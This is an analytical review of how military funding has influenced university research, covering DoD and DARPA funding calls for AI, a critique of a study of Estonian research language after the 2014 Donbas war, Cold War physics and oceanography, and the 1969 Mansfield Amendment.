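| Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, 2022 | Trustworthy autonomous systems for surveillance, logistics, planning and command | Machine learning alone had not produced high levels of autonomy |

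The Mind's Eye call includes a drawing of a boy carrying an object towards a soldier. The camera is supposed to predict, from similar scenes, that the boy will hand the object over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real conflict the soldier might respond with lethal force. The computer vision problem would be much the same in either case, so a researcher could work on it for years without having to consider that the boy might be shot.

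In a 2019 call, DARPA's Strategic Technology Office sought technologies that would give American forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". It wanted to spread the steps of an attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage, across many crewed and uncrewed machines.

DARPA also funds companies, so these calls were not aimed only at universities. Because Widder and colleagues picked calls that mention the battlefield, their examples can't show how much of DARPA's AI research is meant for battlefield use.

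### Who influences whom

Several examples suggest that ideas also move from universities to the military. Calls mention deep learning, graph methods and generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks that improve by competing) only after these had become popular with academics. In one revision of the 2013 Minerva call, officials changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm that was fashionable at the time. Widder and colleagues say that techniques appeared in calls "shortly after" they became prominent, but generative adversarial networks date from 2014, and the MURI topic devoted to them is from the 2024 competition.

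Officials clearly read academic work. The 2025 MURI call includes a physics topic on links between gravity and quantum systems that cites 11 publications, six of them from 2023 or 2024. The academics cited had some influence on the topic, whether or not they ever applied for the money.

The ban on deep learning is the best evidence that officials tried to steer researchers away from what was popular in the field. Deep learning was already very popular with AI researchers in 2017, so applicants who followed the rule had to go against the trend. A few years later, the department had largely adopted deep learning too.

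Academic fields can also converge on the same methods without military influence. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the main archive of research on language technology cited one language model, Google's BERT. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, link this mainly to shared software and ready-trained models, which made it easy for researchers to use the same methods. AI may have become common in military funding calls for the same reasons it spread elsewhere.

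The study also doesn't show what researchers did with the money, because it examines funding calls, which don't always lead to awards. The DoD warns applicants that it may fund none of the proposals on a given topic. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that examining the resulting contracts would deepen their work.

### How yearly tests changed language research

Gururaja and colleagues come closer to describing an effect on researchers. Between November 2022 and May 2023, they interviewed 26 people who work on natural language processing, the field that produced machine translation and chatbots, and asked how the field had changed during their careers.

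The most senior interviewees remembered a small field funded by "patient money" from DARPA, which required no statement of work and no particular results. Researchers built small demonstrations and impressed each other by getting a machine to do something for the first time. By the early 2000s, benchmarks (standard tests used to compare the scores of different methods) had become central. One interviewee attributed much of this change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted measurable progress every year.

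The interviewees disagreed sharply about the results. Some regretted that DARPA had stopped funding ideas that didn't immediately do well on the tests, a change the paper links to the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others thought the tests had rescued the field from methods that were elegant but didn't work, and had given people a common basis for exchanging ideas.

If the critics are right, having to show a better score every year had a large effect on which methods researchers pursued. They could not easily spend ten years on a method that began with poor scores, so DARPA did not need to tell anyone to stop working on neural networks. A study of funding topics would miss this effect, because the official topic, such as translation, could stay the same.

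But the evidence for DARPA's role is thin. It rests on a few people's memories of events 20 years earlier, and those people disagree about who was responsible. Others named two DARPA programme managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears. A published tribute to Wayne discusses a change in the agency's priorities in the mid-1980s, long before Tether arrived. Benchmarks might also have spread without DARPA, because the field was growing too fast for people to judge work by reputation, and statistical methods, which are easy to score, were replacing hand-written rules.

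The sample would also miss anyone who lost DARPA funding in 2002 and left for another career, and the change would have affected those people most. Gururaja and colleagues found interviewees partly through recommendations, mostly at North American institutions, and only included people with at least three publications in the field. In their later study, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman write that the switch to benchmarks "meaningfully affected" the field. The interviews can't establish this, though it may be true.

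### Are researchers free, and are they responsible?

The main argument for military funding of basic research is that it lets academics work without interference. The Office of Naval Research's *Class of 2025 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship (VBFF) Program* (2024) supports this argument. Applicants propose their own projects and can apply under "Other" if their ideas fit none of the listed fields. The office encourages risk-taking and does not accept building a device as a goal in itself. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) also rejects proposals that are too applied. Academics can generally publish what they find.

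Widder and colleagues reply that the department sets the limits of this freedom. Applicants who want to win funding have to think about their work as the military would, and the label "basic" then gives them "moral wiggle room" to ignore the military purpose. Such labels can be applied loosely. In Carnegie Mellon's debate about military funding, an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher counted as "non-weapons" research because the university itself had not put weapons on it.

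The fellowship's objectives support part of this reply. They include training students "for the defense workforce", building long-term relationships with academics and increasing the number of experts the department can call on. The department expects fellows and their students to attend events, which may include visits to military laboratories, and it may encourage fellows to join its advisory boards. An academic could therefore choose the research question freely and still give the department much of what it wanted.

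The argument over responsibility is much older than these calls. *Computing, research, and war*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, described American AI research as "mainly a story about military support". The latest version of the argument is *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), presented at a workshop on AI and peace. It uses the term "implicated subject" for someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it. On this view, AI researchers are implicated in AI-enabled weapons even if they never work on one, because they help to produce the technology and receive grants, salaries and status in return. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say they aim to find ways of changing the system, not to assign guilt.

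They recommend refusing military funding where possible. Researchers who can't refuse should examine how their work serves military aims and look for ways to sabotage those aims through collective action. Sabotage is hard to reconcile with accepting a grant in good faith. They recognise that a doctoral student on a visa has far less freedom to protest than a tenured professor. One of them, Gururaja, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own work.

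Refusing military funding may not keep research out of weapons, since the military can read published papers whoever paid for them. *When Failures Travel* adds that even published failures help military researchers, who learn which methods and datasets to avoid. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia answer that funding also makes military work seem normal and helps people and knowledge move between universities and the armed forces. The fellowship's objectives suggest the department would agree that funding builds these ties, though it considers them a benefit.

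To show that the issue is urgent, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the DoD's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, when it made up 95% of the federal total. Academics depend on the department much less than this suggests, because potential value is not the same as money spent and much of the money presumably goes to companies. The DoD pays for about 29% of university research in computer science.

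Widder et al. and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia make a moral argument that doesn't require anyone to have changed topic. In their view, a researcher whose work stayed exactly the same after a military grant would be just as implicated as one who switched to drones. Someone could accept this argument and still think the money had little effect on what universities study.

### The end of Minerva

Minerva was controversial for most of its existence. Redden (2020) reported that some social scientists worried that Pentagon money was shaping their field, while supporters valued the research and the contact it created between academics and the military. In February 2020 the first Trump administration proposed ending the Basic Research Office's contribution, about $11.4 million that year, and stopping 23 projects early. The programme survived, and the Department of Defense opened another competition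 with full applications due on 28 February 2025.

A week after that deadline, the department announced it was scrapping its whole social science portfolio. It presented the decision as a way to save money and concentrate on essential technologies, in a press release reproduced in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025). The cuts stopped 91 studies, according to a report in *Science* quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*. From then on, research had to address "pressing needs to develop and field advanced military capabilities".

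The website Free Government Information lists cancelled projects, including work on climate hazards in the African Sahel and on migration from Central America and West Africa. Evans, who led one of the affected teams, lost three DoD projects, including an Army-funded project on AI policy (Evans, 2025).

Some of these researchers probably had trouble finding money elsewhere. The National Institutes of Health also cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation and conspiracy theories, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). The Pentagon now has less influence over social science, as critics had wanted, but civilian funders may not replace its money, leaving less research on these subjects.

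### What the department asks for now

The remaining calls are more closely tied to official priorities than most in the study. The Department of War's *Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP)*, which closed to applications in November 2026, offers about $28 million for laboratory equipment. It repeats the department's usual definition of basic research but also states that the research programmes "are defined to advance the administration and agency priorities", in line with the executive order of August 2025. Applicants to the Navy must describe the future naval relevance of their work, and all applicants must explain how the equipment will help educate students in disciplines that matter to the department. Equipment can last for many years, so it may influence a laboratory's choice of projects long after the one-year grant ends.

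The 2026 call for historically Black and tribal colleges offers about $60 million for basic research. A summary by Govly, a site that tracks government contracts, lists the call's focus areas as the department's six critical technologies, including "Applied Artificial Intelligence" and "Scaled Hypersonics". The older calls often gave battlefield uses as examples of where basic research might lead, but for this one officials started with technologies they wanted and asked for the basic research behind them.

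DARPA still looks for academics early in their careers. Its Young Faculty Award has supported more than 500 of them over 20 years and introduces them to the defence department's needs, according to DARPA (2026).

In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation also asked university researchers for ideas for a new programme called AI Forge. The subjects include interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them withstand attack, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*. Many academics study these questions for civilian reasons, so any early grants will probably go to people who were already working on them.

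## Estonian research projects before and after the 2014 war in Donbas

A funding call can go unanswered, so it helps to look at what funded researchers said they would do. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (Gao and Ding, 2026) does this for Estonia, and examines whether the language of the country's research projects changed after war broke out in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, in 2014. Estonia took no part in the war, but it borders Russia, belongs to NATO and the European Union, and had built up its cyber-security institutions after a wave of cyberattacks in 2007.

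The study covers research funding of every kind, most of it civilian. It therefore tests whether a nearby threat can shift a country's research agenda without a military funder choosing the topics, which is a broader kind of influence than that of defence ministry grants.

### The projects and the reference texts

The projects come from the Estonian Research Information System (ETIS), a public database of the country's research. Gao and Ding used 17,952 records, of which 11,555 date from 2000 to 2013 and 6,397 from 2014 to 2019. The projects' funding came from Estonian, European, institutional and private sources.

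To identify crisis-related language, the researchers took 5,449 abstracts about war or other crises from OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications, and paired each with an abstract on an unrelated topic from the same field and year. Without the pairing, Estonian projects in any field that produces many papers about crises would look crisis-related, whatever their topic. Of the crisis abstracts, 2,238 deal explicitly with war and 3,211 with technologies that could be useful in a war or another emergency.

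"Dual-use" is defined broadly here and covers eight areas of capability: computer science, energy, engineering, materials, life science, medicine, food and farming, and the environment. A project on keeping shops supplied during a flood, for example, could score well. Gao and Ding do not report having anyone read a sample of high-scoring projects to check that they had a defence or emergency use.

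### From words to a score

The method turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase in the vocabulary. The number is the term's weight:

w = (1 + ln f) × ln(N / n)

Here f is the number of times the term appears in the text, N is the number of texts and n is the number of texts that contain the term. The second part of the formula gives rare terms more weight. In a collection of 30,000 texts, a term that appears three times in an abstract gets a weight of about 12 if 100 texts contain it, and about 2.3 if 10,000 do.

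Gao and Ding then averaged the crisis texts to get a typical crisis text, p, and averaged their civilian partners to get a typical civilian text, c. The difference between the two gives a direction, d, which they scaled to a length of one:

d = (p − c) / |p − c|

Words more common in crisis texts get positive numbers in this direction, and words more common in civilian texts get negative ones. An invented three-word vocabulary illustrates this.

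| | "drone" | "sensor" | "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crisis text (p) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Typical civilian text (c) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Difference (p − c) | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Direction (d), after dividing by the length, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

A project's score is its projection on this direction, or how far its own list of weights, g, points the same way:

s = (g · d) / (|g| |d|)

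The score can run from −1 to 1. For example, a project that uses sensors to monitor forests might have weights of 0, 1 and 2 for the three words. Multiplying each weight by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives −1. Dividing that by the length of the project's list (√5, or about 2.24) gives a score of −0.45. If the researcher adds drones to the abstract, with a weight of 2, the score rises to 0.11. The increase is the same whether the team has bought drones and redesigned the study or has only rewritten a sentence.

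Gao and Ding calculated separate directions for war in general, explicit war, dual-use technology and each of the eight capability areas. They also recorded the highest of each project's eight capability scores, which they call its "capability maximum".

### A trend with a break in 2014

The next step was to average the scores for each year and fit a straight trend that could jump and change slope in 2014:

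y = α + β₁(t − 2000) + β₂Post + β₃ max(0, t − 2014) + ε

In this model, y is the average score in year t, α is the starting level and β₁ is the yearly trend before 2014. Post is 0 before 2014 and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the jump in 2014. β₃ is the change in the yearly trend afterwards, and ε is the difference between the average score and the fitted line. In 2019, the fitted line differs from the pre-2014 trend, extended to that year, by β₂ + 5β₃.

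| Measure | Jump in 2014 (β₂) | Change in yearly trend (β₃) | Implied change by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use, average | 0.0014 | 0.0003 | 0.0029 |
| Dual-use, weighted by project money | 0.0031 | 0.0000 | 0.0031 |
| Capability maximum, average | 0.0029 | 0.0014 | 0.0099 |
| Explicit war, average | −0.0007 | −0.0003 | −0.0022 |
| Explicit war, weighted by project money | 0.0021 | −0.0003 | 0.0006 |

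From 2014, dual-use and capability language in Estonian research projects rose relative to its earlier trend, while explicit war language did not. When Gao and Ding gave better-funded projects more weight, most of the dual-use increase came at once, in 2014. When they counted projects equally, the increase was more gradual, but the two measures ended at nearly the same level. They conclude that the language changed first in larger awards. Explicit war language also jumped among the larger awards, though the evidence for this is weaker and most of the increase had disappeared by 2019.

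The dual-use change of 0.0029 is large relative to the yearly scores. It is about a third of their average (0.0085) and 1.8 times their standard deviation, which measures how much they normally vary. It is tiny on the scale from −1 to 1, as are nearly all average scores, because real abstracts contain so many different words. However, nearly half of the change comes from the jump in 2014, which is not clearly different from zero. The change in trend alone gives 0.0015.

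Gao and Ding also counted how many later projects used enough dual-use language to have ranked in the top tenth before 2014. Their coefficients imply that by 2019 the share of such projects was 3.8 percentage points higher than the old trend would have given, or roughly 40 more projects in an average year of about 1,070. If the war caused this increase, it had a noticeable effect for a small country, though Estonia's researchers did not turn en masse towards security.

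### Which subjects gained

Computer science had the largest gain among the eight capability areas. Its average score rose about 26%, from 0.0072 before 2014 to 0.0091 afterwards. Energy rose from 0.0076 to 0.0093 and engineering from 0.0096 to 0.0111. Scores for materials and life science fell.

These scores are averages over all projects, including those in history and linguistics. The computer science score could therefore rise either because computer scientists moved towards crisis-related problems or because Estonia funded more computer science.

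A simple before-and-after comparison also includes any trend that was already under way. The midpoints of the two periods are ten years apart, so a score that rose steadily by 0.00019 a year from 2000 to 2019 would show the same gain of 0.0019 even if nothing changed in 2014. Gao and Ding tested for a change in the computer science trend after 2014 and found essentially none. Materials was the only area with a clear change, and its trend turned down.

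They also describe a temporary narrowing of the research portfolio, measured with Shannon entropy, which is highest when all areas have equal shares (2.08 for eight areas). The portfolio's entropy reached its lowest yearly value in 2016 and then partly recovered. The narrowing looks slight over the whole period, since the formula gives 1.99 for the average scores before 2014 and 1.96 for those afterwards.

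The capability maximum is harder to interpret, because its trend rose by 0.0014 a year while none of the eight areas had a change in trend above 0.0001. Projects' highest scores can rise without a change in the averages if the scores become more spread out. The scores for war in general fit this explanation, because more projects passed the top-tenth threshold although the trend in the average did not change.

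More specialised projects would spread the scores out, but so might gaps in the records. Only 59% of the records have an English abstract, and abstracts in the original language became scarcer after 2015. Estonian words hardly occur in the English reference texts, so if they count towards the length of a project's word list, they pull its score towards zero. Having fewer of them would then move scores away from zero in either direction. Gao and Ding's year-by-year estimates adjust for missing abstracts, English text, length and field, and dual-use language is still generally above its 2013 level. The formula for their trend model includes none of these adjustments.

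### Problems with the earlier trend

The trend model's results all depend on a straight line fitted to the years 2000 to 2013, but dual-use language started high in that period, dropped in 2004 and then slowly recovered.

For example, suppose a score is 10 every year until 2003, drops to 6 in 2004 and then climbs by 0.2 a year until 2019. The best-fitting straight line through the years before 2014 slopes down by 0.2 a year because the early scores are high. The model therefore estimates a jump of 1.7 in 2014 and an increase of 0.4 in the yearly trend, even though nothing unusual happened that year.

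The early drop may reflect the database more than the research. Linde writes in *The Estonian Research Information System (ETIS) as a resource for scholars* that Estonia had no central system for research records before ETIS, and each institution kept its own. The number of recorded projects grew quickly in the early 2000s and became more stable after 2004. Starting the analysis in 2005 would be a simple way to check this, although it would leave only nine years before the war.

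The average dual-use score does not appear to have risen steadily after 2014 either. Gao and Ding's correlations with the fighting show that the yearly averages, from lowest to highest, were those for 2017, 2018, 2014, 2016, 2015 and 2019. So the average was lower in 2017 and 2018 than in 2014, when the war began, and 2019, the last year of data, has a large influence on the result.

### Twenty yearly figures

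The study uses nearly 18,000 projects, but its trend model has only 20 observations, one for each year, and six of them come after the break. Successive years also tend to resemble each other, partly because the same funding programmes run for several years, so the 20 observations are less informative than 20 unrelated ones would be.

Gao and Ding tried to allow for this with a standard correction, Newey-West standard errors with a one-year lag. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) tested the same correction on simulated data with the same kind of break. The margins of error were too narrow, so intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time often did so less than 90% of the time, except in the longest series. In a real example on hospital infections, the p value for the jump (the probability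 of a result at least that strong by chance alone) ranged from 0.002 to 0.095 depending on the method, and Newey-West gave the lowest.

The change in trend for average dual-use language has a p value of 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, so it might well not hold under a different method. The capability results have p values of about 0.001 or less and would be more likely to hold, though a better margin of error would not fix an earlier trend that fits the data badly.

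Real changes are also easy to miss in short series. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) found that with 20 time points and moderate similarity between neighbouring ones, a jump must be about three times as large as the typical random disturbance to have an 80% chance of being detected. A modest rise in explicit war language could therefore have gone unnoticed, although the estimates for the average project suggest a fall.

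### What else changed around 2014

The study has no comparison country unaffected by the war, so the model's estimate of the change in 2014 also includes the effects of the many other events in Estonia at about that time.

On 21 January 2014, before the fighting in Donbas began, Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, approved the *Estonian Research and Development and Innovation Strategy 2014-2020* (2014). Its three growth areas were information technology (including cybersecurity and robotics), health technology and more effective use of resources. It also gave research the general task of helping to ensure "energy and food security". The scores for computer science, energy, food and medicine all rose in Gao and Ding's results. The score for materials science fell, although the strategy favoured that field too. Still, the strategy explains the rise in computer science at least as well as the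 war does.

The Estonian grant system was also changing. The Estonian Research Council's *Estonian Research 2019* (2019) describes how two new kinds of grant replaced the old ones between 2012 and 2016. In 2010 the country had 548 small grants averaging about €12,500 a year. In 2018 the council made 43 new awards averaging €93,000 a year. Spending on new institutional grants, which the council awarded only from 2013 to 2015, rose from €7.7 million in 2013 to €24.7 million in 2014.

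The claim that larger awards moved first has a serious problem. Gao and Ding assigned each project's total funding to a single year, so a few big grants that started in 2014 could change the weighted average a lot. A laboratory that replaced several small grants with one large one would also have written a new abstract, perhaps with more about practical benefits, even if its experiments stayed the same.

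European funding also changed in 2014, when Horizon 2020 replaced the EU's previous main research programme and brought new calls and priorities. The Estonian Research Council also reports that EU structural funds, a large part of the country's public research money, arrived very unevenly, and that in 2016 public research spending fell to its lowest share of the economy in a decade. A study that separated Estonian from European funding could test some of these explanations, but Gao and Ding combined the two.

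Computer science was also growing elsewhere. Funding for AI research rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, not adjusted for inflation, according to OECD figures reported in Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021). Most of that money came from places much further from Donbas than Estonia is.

ETIS does not include secret defence research, so the study would understate the war's effect if the war led mainly to classified projects.

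### The perfect match with the fighting

Gao and Ding also compared research language with the amount of fighting. They ranked the years from 2014 to 2018 by number of recorded conflict events, and the following years, 2015 to 2019, by average dual-use language. The two orders were identical, which gives a rank correlation of 1, the highest possible.

Five years can be arranged in 120 orders. Two of these, the perfect match and its exact reverse, are at least as extreme as the result, so the p value should be 2/120, or 0.017. Gao and Ding report 0.025, probably because they used a rule that Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend for tests that use a random sample of orders. The rule adds one to both the count of extreme results and the total, to account for the observed order. Applying it to all 120 orders gives 3/121, or 0.025, but counts the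 observed order twice, which makes the result look slightly weaker than it was.

The number of tests is a much bigger problem. Gao and Ding compared four measures of language with four measures of conflict, both in the same year and a year later, which makes 32 tests. About one result below 0.05 would be expected by chance alone, and they found one. A standard correction for 32 tests would require a p value below 0.0016, which no ranking of five or six years can produce. To their credit, they call this part of the study exploratory and print all 32 results.

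The match also depends on a change of database. Gao and Ding used the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) for 2014 to 2017 and a more detailed source, ACLED, for 2018 and 2019. ACLED's *Country/time-period coverage* lists Ukraine only from January 2018. The number of events therefore jumped from 184 in 2017 to 13,157 in 2018, making 2018 the most violent year in the ranking. In UCDP's *Ukraine* (2022), which uses one source throughout, 2018 had the fewest deaths of the five years, at 243, compared with 4,441 in 2014. Ranking the years by those deaths reduces the correlation with the next year's dual-use language from 1 to 0. Deaths are not the same as events, but a real link between the war and Estonian research should not depend so heavily on the choice of database.

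### Relabelling, sorting or redirection

Gao and Ding interpret their results as a change in technical capabilities "rather than administrative relabeling", because explicit war language did not become more common. This rules out only relabelling that used such language. An Estonian engineer who wanted to make an old project sound timely in 2016 would have been more likely to mention resilience or security of supply than artillery, and those words could also raise the dual-use score.

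The data cannot separate sorting from redirection either, because yearly averages do not track individual researchers. The 40 or so extra projects could belong to newcomers who had always worked on networks and power grids, or to established researchers who had changed their questions. Gao and Ding cite research on how hard it is to change topic to argue that researchers probably moved to neighbouring subjects. That is plausible, but they measured only a change in the wording of the whole portfolio, and even the timing of that change is uncertain.

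The ETIS database also holds researchers' CVs, publications and project reports, and researchers use it to apply for national grants, according to a presentation by Kalmer Lauk of the University of Tartu. A better study could use these records to follow individual researchers from before 2014 and check their abstracts against their published methods.

Rejected applications would be especially useful, if the research council allowed access to them. If dual-use language rose equally in successful and unsuccessful proposals, applicants had changed what they offered, but if it rose only in the successful ones, reviewers had probably started to choose differently.

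To isolate the war's effect, researchers would also need a comparison country. Portugal or Ireland would be more suitable than Latvia or Lithuania, which felt the same threat as Estonia. The project texts may be fairly easy to get, since the OECD's *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* searched project records in 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) used simulations to compare four of the ways to add a comparison group to a model with a break.

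Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provides a second test. The shock was much larger, and Estonia's grant system had finished its main transition by then. Estonia has also begun to fund defence research more openly. The Baltic Times' *Estonia to Support Defense Technology and AI Development with €15 Million* (2026) reports that the education ministry announced nearly €15 million in August 2026 for two projects on defence technology and defence-related AI. Because this money is explicitly labelled, researchers can identify who received it and look up what they were studying in 2021, before the invasion.

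## What happened when American military money left universities

The Estonian study looks for changes in research after a threat appeared. Researchers can also test a funder's influence by looking at what happens after the funder leaves. In the early 1970s, the US military withdrew most of its money from university research. American physicists in particular had depended on that money for a quarter of a century, and historians still disagree about how it had affected physics.

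### The dispute over Cold War physics

The military provided 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman that Kaiser (2020) shows MIT students in *Physics in the 20th Century*. The figures probably count the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, as military.

Forman's *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) makes the best-known case that this money changed physics itself. Quantum electronics uses the way atoms and molecules absorb and give off energy to build devices such as the laser and its predecessor the maser, which amplifies microwaves. Forman argued that physicists drifted away from trying to understand nature and towards techniques that would give the armed services the better radar, communications and navigation they wanted. Many physicists believed they were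 using the military's money to pursue their own interests, but Forman thought the military gained more from the arrangement than they did.

The career of Charles Townes, who led the team at Columbia University that built the first maser, shows how hard it is to judge whether military money redirected research. In the late 1950s, while Townes was negotiating an Air Force contract, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organise a conference on the technological uses of the techniques behind the maser, which its scientists thought were revolutionising microwave technology. The organisers called the 1959 meeting "Quantum Electronics–Resonance Phenomena", which placed the subject between physics and engineering. The Navy therefore helped to bring a new field together, but it was asking Townes to continue work he already did, since he had built his maser several years earlier. A historian looking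 for a military influence that changed the direction of his research would probably have to go back to the Second World War, when he worked on radar.

In *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles objected that Forman's argument assumes a true physics from which the military led physicists astray. He argued that there is no such thing, because physics is whatever physicists do, and that they have always needed somebody to pay for it. In the 1930s, for example, they raised money for particle accelerators partly by promising medical benefits.

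Kevles is right that nobody can measure a distortion without an undistorted version to compare it with, but a weaker form of Forman's claim could still be true. American physicists might have studied different topics if a civilian agency had paid them, even if neither set of topics was the natural one. Evidence for this is hard to find because when 98% of the money comes from one kind of source, there is hardly anyone to use as a comparison group.

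The military also paid for physics with no obvious use in war. From September 1956 the Air Force strongly supported gravitation research through a laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, according to *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016). An aircraft manufacturer, the Glenn L. Martin Company, had set up its own institute for basic research the year before. Some people in the aviation industry then hoped to control gravity, so these sponsors may have had a practical interest, but physicists could use their money to work on Einstein's equations. This fits Kevles's view better than Forman's but doesn't settle the matter, because a funder can support every branch of physics and still change the proportions by giving electronics far more than gravity.

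Glantz and Albers (1974) argued in *Department of Defense R & D in the University* that DoD officials had definite purposes in mind, at least by the end of the period. They concluded that the department designs its research programmes "intelligently so that they meet projected military needs". Noam Chomsky has argued instead that the Pentagon was mainly a convenient way for the government to develop the electronics industry at the taxpayer's expense.

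If Glantz and Albers are right, officials chose their projects well, but they could have done this by sorting, without changing any professor's direction.

### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

Oceanographers depended on the military for longer than most physicists did, partly because they needed ships. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, used archives to study their relationship with the US Navy in *Science on a Mission* (2021). The Navy wanted to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it needed to know how sound travels through water of different temperatures, how the deep ocean moves and what the sea floor looks like.

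Some of the resulting knowledge had little to do with submarines. The Navy paid for *Alvin*, a small research submersible that could carry three people to the deep sea floor. A civilian agency would probably not have built such a vessel in the early 1960s. In 1977 scientists used *Alvin* to explore hot springs near the Galápagos Islands and found clams and giant worms living around them in complete darkness. These animals depend on bacteria that get their energy from chemicals in the water, whereas nearly all the life biologists then knew depended on sunlight.

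The expedition had no biologists on board because it had set out to study geology and chemistry. Oreskes argues that the neglect of biology went well beyond this expedition. Scientists who worked for the Navy came to think of the ocean as something that sound and submarines pass through, and paid little attention to the life in it.

This became a problem for some of them in the 1990s. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so a group led from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California proposed to measure global warming by sending low-frequency sound across the Pacific and timing its arrival. People who feared the sound would harm whales fiercely opposed the plan. Nobody could say with much confidence whether they were right, because scientists had done little research on how such noise affects whales, even though navies had been making noise in the sea for decades.

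The whale example is fairly good evidence that a question was neglected, since the Navy had the money and the sound sources to study it earlier, but it is weaker evidence that the Navy drew researchers away from studying whales. The physicists working on underwater sound might never have wanted to study animals, and marine biologists had other funders, such as fisheries agencies. The Navy could have caused the same neglect just by funding one part of oceanography much more generously than the rest.

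### The Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s many students and academics wanted the military off campus because of the Vietnam War, and some members of Congress thought the Department of Defense was funding research outside its responsibilities. The best-known result was the Mansfield Amendment, named after the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, signed on 19 November 1969, barred the department from spending that year's money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

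This was close to what formal policy already required. Under a 1954 executive order, the civilian NSF was to take increasing responsibility for general basic research, while other agencies supported basic research in areas closely related to their missions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, found that Air Force officials had taken a very broad view of what was closely related to their mission. GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control over the Basic Research Program* examined the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which was supporting about 1,200 projects, most of them proposed and carried out by university researchers. The office had renewed about three-quarters of its grants and contracts at least once, and didn't record why it was supporting each project.

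One project that the auditors thought had little to do with the Air Force was a $261,000 study of how computers could analyse English sentences, for uses such as translation and indexing. Military officials now ask for a great deal of research on language software.

The deputy secretary of defense said the amendment changed nothing, but he ordered the services to review all their research. The Air Force office then disqualified 115 projects, a tenth of those it was supporting.

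The Defense Department gave reviewers no common criteria. According to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970), each service made up its own procedures, and senior officials often overruled junior ones. Army field offices disqualified 28 projects that were using 1970 money, and headquarters restored 14. The Navy's first reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but the final number of rejections was 47.

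The examples that the auditors collected suggest that usefulness to the military was not the main test.

| Project | Sponsor and money | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing tooth decay through diet | Navy, $256,000 over 14 years | Most sailors did not serve for long enough |
| Mathematical theory | Army, $343,000 over 15 years | Not directly relevant to the Army's needs |
| A theory of violent protest and social movements | Air Force, $230,000 since 1966 | More relevant to the State Department |
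| 26 nuclear physics projects | Air Force, $12 million | A job for the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA |
| A better rabies vaccine | Air Force, $56,800 | Not a uniquely military problem, and a civilian centre already worked on it |

The Air Force even dropped studies of collisions between birds and aircraft. When reviewers disqualified a project, it was generally because civilians had the same problem, a civilian agency was responsible for it, or the research was too far from any application.

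In total the services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Of these, 220 were using money from fiscal year 1970, and they accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2%, of the $379 million available for research that year. The eventual loss would have been larger, because many of these projects could have expected renewal. For example, 72 Air Force projects were due to get $3.9 million in 1970 but had received nearly $19 million in earlier years.

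The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) disqualified none of its projects. It interpreted the law more broadly than the services did, and even kept a $9.6 million project on computer tools for behavioural science that the auditors thought resembled NSF work. ARPA was the main funder of early AI research in the United States, and histories of AI sometimes blame the amendment for AI laboratories' trouble getting money later in the 1970s. Any such effect must have been indirect, for example through officials becoming more careful about what they approved.

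The strict test lasted less than 11 months. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, signed on 7 October 1970, required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" and left the secretary of defense to decide whether a project had one. Almost any physics experiment could probably meet that requirement. In the next section, Congress called for more government support for basic science, with a larger share of it coming through the NSF.

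The review probably led to much relabelling. To keep a project, its manager had to explain in writing how it related to a military function, and officials also wanted a summary of its military purpose in layman's terms. A historian who compared the department's files from 1968 and 1970 would therefore find the research described in much more military terms in 1970, even in projects whose experiments had not changed.

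### A fall of nearly two-thirds

The disqualified projects accounted for only a small part of the funding universities lost. By the mid-1970s, the Department of Defense's funding of university research had fallen by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered, according to *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026).

They attribute the fall to several political pressures, including the amendment. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) describes a powerful antiwar movement on campuses and "extraordinary cuts" to federal science funding under President Nixon. Columbia Magazine's *A Brief History of Science Funding* adds that members of Congress had begun to ask what taxpayers were getting for their money and that the economy was getting worse.

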